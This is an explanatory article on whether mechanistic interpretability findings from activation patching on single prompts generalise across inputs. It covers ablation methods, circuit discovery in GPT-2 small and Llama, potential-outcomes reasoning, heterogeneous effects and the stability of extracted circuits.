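# Do mechanisms found on single inputs hold across a language model's inputs?

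## What does it mean for a part of a model to matter on one prompt?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Its basic experiment on language models is an intervention, in which a researcher runs the model on a prompt, alters the output of one part during the run, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the prediction changes a lot, the part matters for that prompt. Papers often go on to make broader claims about how the model performs a whole task. How well the experiments support those claims depends on what the researcher altered and on which prompts.

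### The model and the task

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens and brings a mixture of information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small neural network that works on each position separately. Attention heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, this means the output of any component can influence any later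 one.

A component here is any part of the model that one can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron, and an edge is a connection between two components. GPT-2 small, the old and tiny model on which much of this work began, has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it, with heads and MLP blocks as the components. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

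The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. If A is the indirect object (Mary, who gets the drink) and B is the subject (John), the names in this example follow the order ABBA, counting the missing last word. If the first clause is "When John and Mary went to the shop", the order is BABA. The answer and the rule for finding it are the same, but the names are in different positions. Some datasets balance the two orders. The one in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has 100 prompts for every combination of template and name order, 3,000 in all.

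Researchers measure how strongly the model favours the right name with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When the difference is zero, the two names are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of Mary by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts.

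Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference between Mary and John to the alternatives. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the names from whether a name comes next at all. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. Its weakness is that a change that merely damages the model lowers whichever name was ahead, so if the wrong name was ahead, the damage looks like an improvement.

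### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model on a clean prompt but replaces a component's activation (its output during a run) with the activation it has on a counterfactual prompt, which many papers call the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence, the counterfactual prompt can change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher first runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one chosen head, H, with H's output on the counterfactual prompt. All later layers compute as usual on the altered stream. The numbers below are invented.

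| Run | Prompt ends | Output of H taken from | Logit of Mary | Logit of John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gave a drink to | clean run | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual | Mary gave a drink to | counterfactual run | 12.6 | 15.9 | −3.3 |
| Patched, removing | John gave a drink to | counterfactual run | 14.9 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Patched, restoring | Mary gave a drink to | clean run | 13.0 | 15.6 | −2.6 |

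The per-prompt effect of H is the patched result minus the clean one: 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. With H's normal output gone, the model still picks Mary, but with much less confidence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the counterfactual, Mₑ(x) the activation of component e on x, and Y the output measure. For one fixed pair of prompts this number is exact. There is nothing to estimate, since the researcher can run the network under both conditions and subtract.

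The last row of the table shows the opposite procedure, in which the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and patches in H's clean output. This raises the logit difference from −3.3 to −2.6, a gain of 0.7. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch in this restoring direction and divide the gain by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For H that gives 0.7/6.8, or about 0.10. The removing patch moved the logit difference by 1.5, or 0.22 of the same gap.

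The two figures differ because removal tests whether an activation is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with toy circuits. If the output needs both component A and component B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it, because the other still has its counterfactual value. If either component alone is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but removing only one has no effect, so neither appears to matter. Trained models contain this kind of redundancy, such as backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

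The result also depends on the counterfactual. Patching detects only components whose activation differs between the two prompts. A head that detects English text has the same output on both, so its measured effect is zero even if the model needs it. If the second clause had begun with "Alice", no name would occur twice, and the patch would also have revealed components that signal repetition regardless of which name is repeated. So "the effect of H" is shorthand for the effect of H on this prompt, with this counterfactual, patched in this direction.

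### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by replacing its output, and the methods differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. Resample ablation is another name for the kind of patching that removes a component's contribution.

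Suppose, again with invented figures, that one number in a head's output is always between 5 and 7, depending on the name in the sentence. Replacing it with zero gives the later layers a value they never receive on real text, so we may learn little about the head's normal role from how they react. Replacing it with the mean, 6, keeps the constant part and removes only the information about the name. A resampled value, such as 5.2, is also realistic, but it carries information about a different name, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

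Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with their means instead. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

### The circuit of 2022

With these tools, Wang and colleagues produced what was then, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model. They described a circuit, a small set of components and edges that together account for a behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass this information to the final position, where it lowers the attention that Name Mover Heads give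 to "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output instead. Another class, the Negative Name Mover Heads, pushes the output away from the right answer.

They traced this chain backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections, and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To test the circuit as a whole, they mean-ablated every head outside it and left the MLP blocks alone. The average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. How closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour is called its faithfulness.

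In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) also found the circuit's classes of heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium, though a negative head there behaved differently from its counterparts in the small model.

Other results show that the choice of method can greatly change the findings. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small one head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts and counting a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured probability and used a swapped name as the counterfactual, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads. When they instead added random noise to the name, they detected two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness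 of the original 26 heads, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, as 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

### From scores to a circuit

Few researchers now trace a circuit by hand. Automated methods score every edge on every prompt, then use the scores to select the circuit's edges. Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per edge per prompt for exact scores, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Most work therefore relies on attribution scores, which use gradients to approximate each edge's effect on each prompt.

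The basic method is edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient, the rate at which a loss L (for instance, minus the logit difference) changes with the input to v. If the activation would move by 2 units and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the score is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The price is the assumption that the slope at the clean prompt holds all the way to the counterfactual. Where the loss is flat at the clean value and steep a little further on, EAP gives a score near zero to an edge whose replacement would change the output a great deal.

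Hanna and colleagues introduced a fix, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the two inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, and plain EAP scores always correlated less strongly. Neither method fully replaces exact patching, however. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

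Once the edges have scores, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) sorts them by absolute score and keeps the top k. The absolute value matters because an edge that works against the right answer is also part of what the model does. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the current routine: score each edge on each prompt, average over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on held-out prompts. Li and Subramani instead extract a separate prompt circuit from each of 1,000 prompts and build the task circuit from components that recur in at least a given share of those circuits, such as half.

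Faithfulness in this setting is usually (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full model's result on the clean prompts, b′ is its result on the counterfactual prompts, and m is the result of the circuit alone. With the invented figures from the table, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 2.5 scores (2.5 + 3.3)/(3.5 + 3.3), or 0.85. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

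Researchers compare two circuits by their overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of elements the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Overlap doesn't show how faithful one circuit will be on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a word ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). The two circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

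### From "mattered here" to "performs the task"

A patching experiment on the Mary and John sentence supports the claim that head H mattered on that sentence. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, that H is one of the heads the model uses to identify indirect objects. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not extend beyond the distribution of prompts used to produce them, and averaging over many prompts does not by itself justify the broader claim. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard routine is based on the assumption that one mechanism serves every example of a task, and that it has no step that would reveal whether different examples use different mechanisms.

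An average effect can hide differences between prompts. In a hypothetical test on 100 ABBA prompts and 100 BABA prompts, head H has an effect of −1.5 on every prompt, while head K has an effect of −3.0 on every ABBA prompt and no effect on the BABA prompts. Both heads average −1.5, so they rank equally by average effect, and a circuit chosen on that basis will include both or neither. Yet "K performs the task" is false for half of the prompts in the average.

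## What must a claim about all inputs specify?

Head K averages −1.5 only because the hypothetical test had as many ABBA prompts as BABA prompts. Every average effect depends on choices of this kind, and a claim about a model's inputs in general has to state them. Méloux and colleagues write the average effect of component e as an expectation,

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], with the pair (x, x′) drawn from D.

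S(e, x, x′) is the per-prompt effect, the patched result minus the clean one. D is a joint distribution that assigns a probability to every pair of clean and counterfactual prompts. Running every pair and weighting each effect by the pair's probability would give μₑ exactly, but researchers usually estimate it by the mean effect over a finite dataset drawn from D.

The experimenter sets D by choosing how often each clean prompt occurs and how to make a counterfactual for it, so D is part of the experiment's design rather than a fact about the model.

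### The prompts

Head K's average effect would be −3.0 on a dataset of only ABBA prompts, 0 on one of only BABA prompts, and −2.4 on one with 80% ABBA prompts, even though the network is the same in each case. Two papers could therefore report −2.4 and 0 for the same head and both be correct, as long as each states which prompts it used.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages each attention head's effect over datasets in all of the paper's input formats instead of a single one. The prompts give a model a few examples of a rule and leave the last one open: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?. The corrupted version pairs unrelated words, such as house → cold. A head's effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer, "dirty", when the head's mean activation from intact prompts replaces its activation on the corrupted prompt. A head that works in only one format would score lower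 on this average than on an average over that format alone.

### The counterfactuals and the intervention

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions, notes that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". Some of its counterfactual prompts change the correct option's symbol, and others change the option's content. A component that tracks which letter is correct should respond to a change of symbol but may not respond at all to a change of content.

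The choice of counterfactual also affects which heads appear in the IOI circuit. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their average effect over 1,000 prompt pairs. When the counterfactual had three unrelated names, head 5 of layer 5, one of the Induction Heads that help detect the repeated name, ranked second. When the counterfactual swapped the names, so that one still occurred twice, all four Induction Heads ranked outside the top 26.

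If an experiment adds random noise to the input instead of using a second prompt, the claim must specify the amount of noise. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit they extracted from GPT-2 small changed as they increased the noise. They point out that more noise also changes the question, from which components transmit a small disturbance to which transmit a large one. Asiaee (2026) generalizes this in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* by treating a reported score as an expectation over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. In one of Asiaee's examples, the test swaps each of several internal variables with probability p. A good score at p = 0.1, where the intervention is mild, doesn't support a claim about p = 0.5.

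The direction of patching can matter even more. In the experiments of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, removing the clean activation of L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the Name Mover Heads, lowered the logit difference by only 0.294 on average. Restoring the same activation in the counterfactual run raised it by 2.575. L9H9 is the most important head in the model when measured by restoration, but the twelfth when measured by removal. The paper subtracts the restoration figure from the removal figure and calls the result, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. A negative interaction means that the head contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally. Invented head H from the earlier table has a positive interaction, 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, so the rest of the model amplifies its contribution.

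### Both outcomes for the same prompt

Statisticians have a standard way to describe effects that differ from case to case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts with a population of units, such as patients or pupils, and two treatments. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment it could receive, and the effect on that unit is the difference between the two outcomes. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to the alternative, which in patching is the counterfactual activation.

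Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. In an example from the textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce has the standard treatment and lives another four years, so nobody learns that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Researchers usually get around it by assigning treatments at random and comparing the two groups' averages, which gives an average effect but not the effect on any one person.

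Holland also describes a "scientific solution", which is to apply both treatments to the same unit in turn. This assumes that the response does not depend on when the treatment happens and that the first treatment does not affect the response to the second. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch but not for a child who has just spent a year on a new arithmetic course.

For a language model with fixed weights, both assumptions hold by construction. The unit is a prompt with its counterfactual. Y(1) is the output measure when the component runs normally, and Y(0) is the same measure when the researcher has patched or ablated the component. The first run changes nothing in the network, so the second starts from the same state. Asiaee notes that once the input and the intervention are fixed, the network adds no randomness. A blog post, *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*,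 says that with computer programs in general, one can see the other outcome by changing the treatment and running the program again.

Some interpretability work nevertheless assumes that the medical limitation applies to language models. *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a guide to using this framework on circuits, states that the individual effect is "never directly observed for both conditions simultaneously". That is true of Joyce, but both outcomes can be observed for a prompt. The guide's own formula requires both for every prompt, because it subtracts the logit difference with the component ablated from the logit difference with it running, then averages the results over prompts.

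Because of this mistake, the guide recommends causal forests, a method that uses many decision trees to estimate how effects vary between groups. Medical researchers need such methods because at least half of their data is missing. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016), a statistics paper, observes that if we could see all the potential outcomes, we could calculate the individual effects and analyse them with ordinary regression. Interpretability researchers can see all the potential outcomes when they patch exactly and measure logits, but not when they use attribution scores, which only approximate the effects, or measure text that the model samples at random.

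Researchers do not know the effect on prompts they haven't run. With 15 templates, two name orders and 100 names, there are 15 × 2 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 possible IOI prompts, before varying the places and objects. Researchers could run all of them on a small model and calculate the average effect over that population without sampling error. But nobody can list all the sentences in ordinary text that call for an indirect object. A list of exact effects also doesn't show which properties of the prompts make the effects larger or smaller.

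### Averages within groups of prompts

Suppose W is a property of the prompt, such as its length, its syntax or the order of its names. The conditional average effect is

τ(w) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = w],

the average effect among prompts for which W has the value w. This formula subtracts in the opposite order from S, so a positive τ means that the component helps the right answer. For head K, τ(ABBA) = 3.0 and τ(BABA) = 0. A property on which the size or sign of the effect depends, as name order does here, is an effect modifier. The overall average is the sum of the group averages, each multiplied by the share of prompts in that group.

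The guide gives the example of a head whose average effect is 0.3 across all inputs, but 0.9 on syntactically complex inputs and 0 on simple ones. These averages imply that one third of the inputs are complex. If the head has an effect of exactly 0.9 on 100 of 300 prompts and 0 on the other 200, the mean is 0.3, but no prompt has an effect near 0.3. The median is 0. The variance is ⅓ × (0.9 − 0.3)² + ⅔ × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, so the standard deviation is about 0.42, which is larger than the mean.

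The variance of the individual effects splits into two parts:

Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = Var(τ(W)) + E[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | W)].

The between-group part, Var(τ(W)), measures how much the group averages differ. The within-group part is the variance among prompts with the same value of W. The split between the two parts depends on which property the researcher chooses. In the table, 150 of the 300 prompts are long, and these include 90 of the 100 prompts with an effect. The order ABBA also covers 150 prompts, but these include 50 of the prompts with an effect.

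| Property | Group averages | Between groups | Within groups | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex or simple syntax | 0.9 and 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 100% |
| Long or short | 0.54 and 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 32% |
| ABBA or BABA | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0% |

A researcher who looked only at length would find a real pattern and might not notice that length predicts the effect only because long sentences tend to be complex. If they looked only at name order, they would find identical averages and might wrongly conclude that the head behaves the same way everywhere. The guide encourages this second error by interpreting a uniform τ across groups as a sign that the component is "always active". In the last row, τ is uniform even though the head does nothing on two thirds of the prompts.

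Holland suggests dividing a population into subgroups to check whether an effect is constant. If the subgroup averages differ, the effect can't be constant, but if they agree, constancy is only plausible. Researchers can seldom do better with patients, but with a network, a histogram of the 300 individual effects would immediately show the two clusters.

*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* calls the variation in effects that measured properties explain systematic, and the remainder idiosyncratic. In a deterministic network, the tokens of the prompt and its counterfactual fully determine each effect, so the remainder is not noise and some property must account for it, even if that property is only the exact wording. Making every prompt its own group would reduce the within-group variance to zero, but would not predict the effect on a new prompt. A useful effect modifier is a property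 that a researcher can recognise in a new prompt before patching.

### Five different claims

"The head matters for this task" can mean at least five things, and only three of them are true of the head with effects of 0.9 and 0. All five need a threshold for what counts as mattering, because a patch rarely leaves the output exactly unchanged. The table uses a threshold of 0.1 in either direction.

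| Claim | True of the 0.9/0 head? | Can one prompt establish it? | Can one prompt refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matters on some input | Yes | Yes, with an effect above 0.1 | No |
| It matters on most inputs | No, on one third | No | No |
| It matters on average | Yes, the mean is 0.3 | No | No |
| It matters on all inputs | No | No | Yes, with an effect below 0.1 |
| It matters only if the syntax is complex | Yes | No | Yes, with an effect above 0.1 on a simple prompt |

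A single patching experiment can prove that something happens at least once, or disprove a rule by providing a counterexample. It provides almost no evidence about frequencies or averages, however carefully the researcher chooses the prompt. Running more prompts helps estimate both, but how much it helps depends on how the researcher sampled them.

An average above the threshold implies that the component matters on some input, since effects that are all below 0.1 can't average more than 0.1. It doesn't imply that the component matters on most inputs. A component can also matter on every input and have an average effect of zero, if it adds 0.5 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the rest. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal in medicine, where a study found that alcohol raised the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* for younger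 people and lowered it for older ones.

A counterexample can refute only a claim about the same experiment. If someone claims that a head matters on all IOI prompts when the counterfactual has three unrelated names, a zero effect with swapped names doesn't refute the claim. Removing a head can also give a misleadingly low estimate of its effect, as it did for L9H9, so a near-zero effect on one prompt refutes "removing this head always changes the answer's logits" but not "the model always uses this head".

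### Do varying effects reveal a mechanism?

A head may have a large effect on complex sentences and none on simple ones without belonging to a mechanism for handling complex syntax. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, Fu and Slough (2026) argue that differences in effects between groups are often not evidence about mechanisms, although political scientists commonly treat them as such. They surveyed the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals and found that 56% of the quantitative studies estimated how effects varied between groups, and that 95% of the articles reporting such variation treated it as evidence about mechanisms.

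Fu and Slough's main example is an experiment that tells voters about a politician's corruption. The information might reduce support because voters dislike corruption, but it might also work in other ways, such as helping voters coordinate. The effect within any group is the sum of the effects through each mechanism, plus any direct effect. If two groups respond differently, a difference in any of these terms could be responsible. To attribute the gap to distaste for corruption, we have to assume that the other terms are the same in both groups. They call these exclusion assumptions, and the data alone can't confirm them.

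If the assumptions hold, a difference between groups shows that the mechanism is active for at least one person. Finding no difference shows very little, because the mechanism may be inactive or have the same effect on everyone, or the researcher may have picked a property that is irrelevant to it.

The choice of outcome measure can also create variation where the mechanism has none. In Fu and Slough's model, a voter's support for the politician is the sum of partisan loyalty, a random personal element and, for those who receive the information, a penalty for corruption. Let the penalty be 0.5 for everyone and loyalty be 1, 0 or −1. The information then lowers support by 0.5 in all three groups. But people vote for the politician only if their support is above zero. If the random element follows a standard normal distribution, the information lowers the politician's vote share by 19 percentage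 points among neutral voters, 15 among loyal ones and 9 among opponents. Partisanship only determines how close people were to changing their vote, but measuring votes makes it seem to change how they react to corruption.

This part of the argument applies unchanged to language models. A head might add exactly 1 to the logit difference on every prompt. If the clean difference is 1, removing the head lowers the probability of the right name, relative to the wrong one, from 73% to 50%. If the clean difference is 5, the probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. Measured in probabilities, the head looks about twenty times as important on the first prompt. Dividing by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs causes a similar problem, because the same gain of 0.7 counts as 0.10 when the gap is 6.8 and 0.20 when it is 3.5. Asiaee's recovery score also sets negative values to zero, because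 the statistical method requires scores between 0 and 1, so a component that does harm on some prompts appears to have no effect there. An analysis of how effects vary should start from raw logit differences, though even these are only nearly linear in the residual stream.

The problem with equal effects mostly disappears in language models, because a researcher who patches a head intervenes directly on the suspected part. Political scientists can't switch off a voter's distaste for corruption, so they look for signs of it in the differences between groups. If patching a head has an effect of 0.9 on every prompt, the researcher can conclude that the head is active without finding a group of prompts on which it isn't.

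The exclusion assumptions are a harder case. Suppose again that a head matters only on complex sentences. It may write different information into the residual stream on those sentences. It may write the same information on every sentence, but a later head reads it only on complex ones. Or a backup head may take over on simple sentences. All three explanations would produce the same τ(w). Unlike a political scientist, the researcher can test them by comparing the head's activations, patching single connections, or ablating the suspected backup and measuring the effect again.

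Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran tests of the last kind in GPT-2 small, keeping the prompts the same and ablating only the Name Mover Heads. After the ablation, the average contribution of head 2 of layer 10 to the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The contribution of head 2 of layer 11 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so a head that hurts performance in the intact model helps in the ablated one.

Results like these are a problem for any analysis that adds up separate contributions, as Fu and Slough's does. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so no fixed contribution for each group can reproduce both figures.

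How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is small when the clean and counterfactual prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later layers respond linearly between those activations. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of components by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ in one word. On IOI with three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Adding up the components' separate effects is reasonable in the first case and unsafe in the other two. The alternative is to patch components in combination, which is practical for a few components but not for a whole circuit, because the 26 IOI heads have 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million patched runs for each prompt.

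## How much do effects vary between prompts, and how much of that is measurement error?

The hypothetical head with effects of 0.9 and 0 had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.42, or 1.4 times the mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation (CV), lets us compare how much the effects of strong and weak components vary. Méloux and colleagues measured it for edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, calculating the effects exactly, one prompt at a time. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should continue with a two-digit number above 42.

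The standard deviation of the exact effects was about half their mean. For scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects using gradients, it often exceeded the mean. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues describe a component's causal effect as "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property", and argue that circuits inherit and amplify this variance. Effects do differ between prompts, but researchers build circuits from averages, and an average can be nearly constant even if the individual values vary a lot.

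### What the spread consists of

Two edges with a CV of 0.5 can behave quite differently across prompts. If an edge's effects are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the effect is positive on about 98% of prompts. An edge with an effect of 1.25 on 80% of prompts and no effect on the other 20% has the same mean and standard deviation. If an edge has one fixed effect on a share p of prompts and none on the rest, its CV is √((1 − p)/p), so a CV of 1 would mean that the edge has no effect on half of the prompts.

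Some of the spread comes from the experiment's design. Each IOI prompt has its own counterfactual, in which a random name replaces the one in the second clause, so the spread reflects differences between counterfactuals as well as between prompts. A researcher could separate the two by patching the same prompt with many counterfactuals. The usual measure for Greater-Than is a difference in probabilities, which can make equal changes in logits look unequal, as votes did in Fu and Slough's model. Neither effect is measurement error, because repeating the experiment would give exactly the same numbers.

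The attribution scores have a higher CV because of the method, since the network and the prompts are the same. In the IOI results of Méloux and colleagues, EAP scores generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, so EAP doesn't simply add noise. The CV was higher because the mean shrank more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an edge's exact effects have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while its attribution scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The CV rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The smaller mean still matters for choosing a circuit. If all the edges' means shrink in this way, the gaps between them shrink too, and chance differences can more easily change the ranking.

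### How precisely a sample fixes the average

The standard deviation measures how much effects vary between prompts, so it stays about the same however many prompts a researcher runs. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average effect, and equals the standard deviation divided by √n for n independent prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean (a CV of 0.5), the standard error with 100 prompts is 0.5/√100 = 5% of the mean.

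| CV of the effects | Standard error, 100 prompts | Standard error, 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.6% | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 3.2% | 400 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 4.7% | 900 |

The spread that Méloux and colleagues found in exact effects is therefore no reason to expect an unstable average. Even with a coefficient of variation of 1.5, we can estimate the average precisely by automatically generating enough prompts, as long as they are an independent sample of the population in question.

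Adding prompts reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. If EAP underestimates an edge's effect on most prompts, a larger dataset will make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Resampling can't reveal this problem because every resample contains the same bias.

### Do circuits change when the prompts change?

To test this, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits with EAP-IG, the variant that averages gradients over several points. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (SVA), in which "The worker" takes a singular verb and "The workers" takes a plural one.

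They varied the prompts in three ways. First, they bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing prompts at random with replacement until the resample was as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all. They repeated this 100 times and calculated the overlap between every pair of resulting circuits. Second, they generated new datasets with the same prompt generator. Third, they replaced prompts with paraphrases. The table gives the mean overlap for each combination of model and task with published results.

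| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
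| Published mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean without SVA | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The published means are not quite comparable because the paraphrasing experiment left out SVA. Excluding SVA from the bootstrap results as well makes the bootstrap look even more disruptive. GPT-2 small's perfect scores on SVA also mean little, since that circuit has only one edge.

Méloux and colleagues found more stable circuits in GPT-2 small than in the Llama models, and suggest that circuit discovery may be harder in larger models. The single-edge circuit contributes to that impression. On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits are much more stable under the bootstrap, but on new datasets they are only slightly more stable than the base Llama model's (0.88 against 0.86).

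The proposed threshold for stability is an overlap of 0.8. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 if they share about 89% of their edges. The threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. Replacing one edge out of 7 gives an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing 11 edges out of 100 gives 89/111, or 0.80. The only bootstrap result above the threshold is for the single-edge circuit.

A circuit can also pass this test but fail to reproduce the model's predictions. Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. Llama's circuits for subject-verb agreement (SVA) have an overlap of 0.80 across new datasets, but their circuit error is 77%, even though it was measured on the same prompts used to find them.

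### How a stable average can give an unstable circuit

Selecting a circuit means keeping or dropping each edge based on its average effect, so a tiny change in an average near the cut-off can change the decision. Suppose two edges compete for the last place in a circuit. Their average effects are 0.100 and 0.098, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is only about 5% of its value. But if the two effects vary independently, the standard error of their difference is 0.007, more than three times the gap, and the weaker edge would take the last place in about 39% of samples. Making the gap twice its standard error would require about 5,000 prompts.

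Neither possible circuit is badly wrong here, because the swapped edges are almost equally important. An overlap score still drops as much for this swap as it would for losing the circuit's most important edge.

If a weak edge has an average effect of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its coefficient of variation is 25, and 100 prompts are not enough to establish even the sign of its average effect. If a small circuit explains a task, most of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges must be weak. With so many candidates, some will by chance rank higher than they should. Ranking by absolute score makes this more likely, because an error in either direction can raise an edge's rank.

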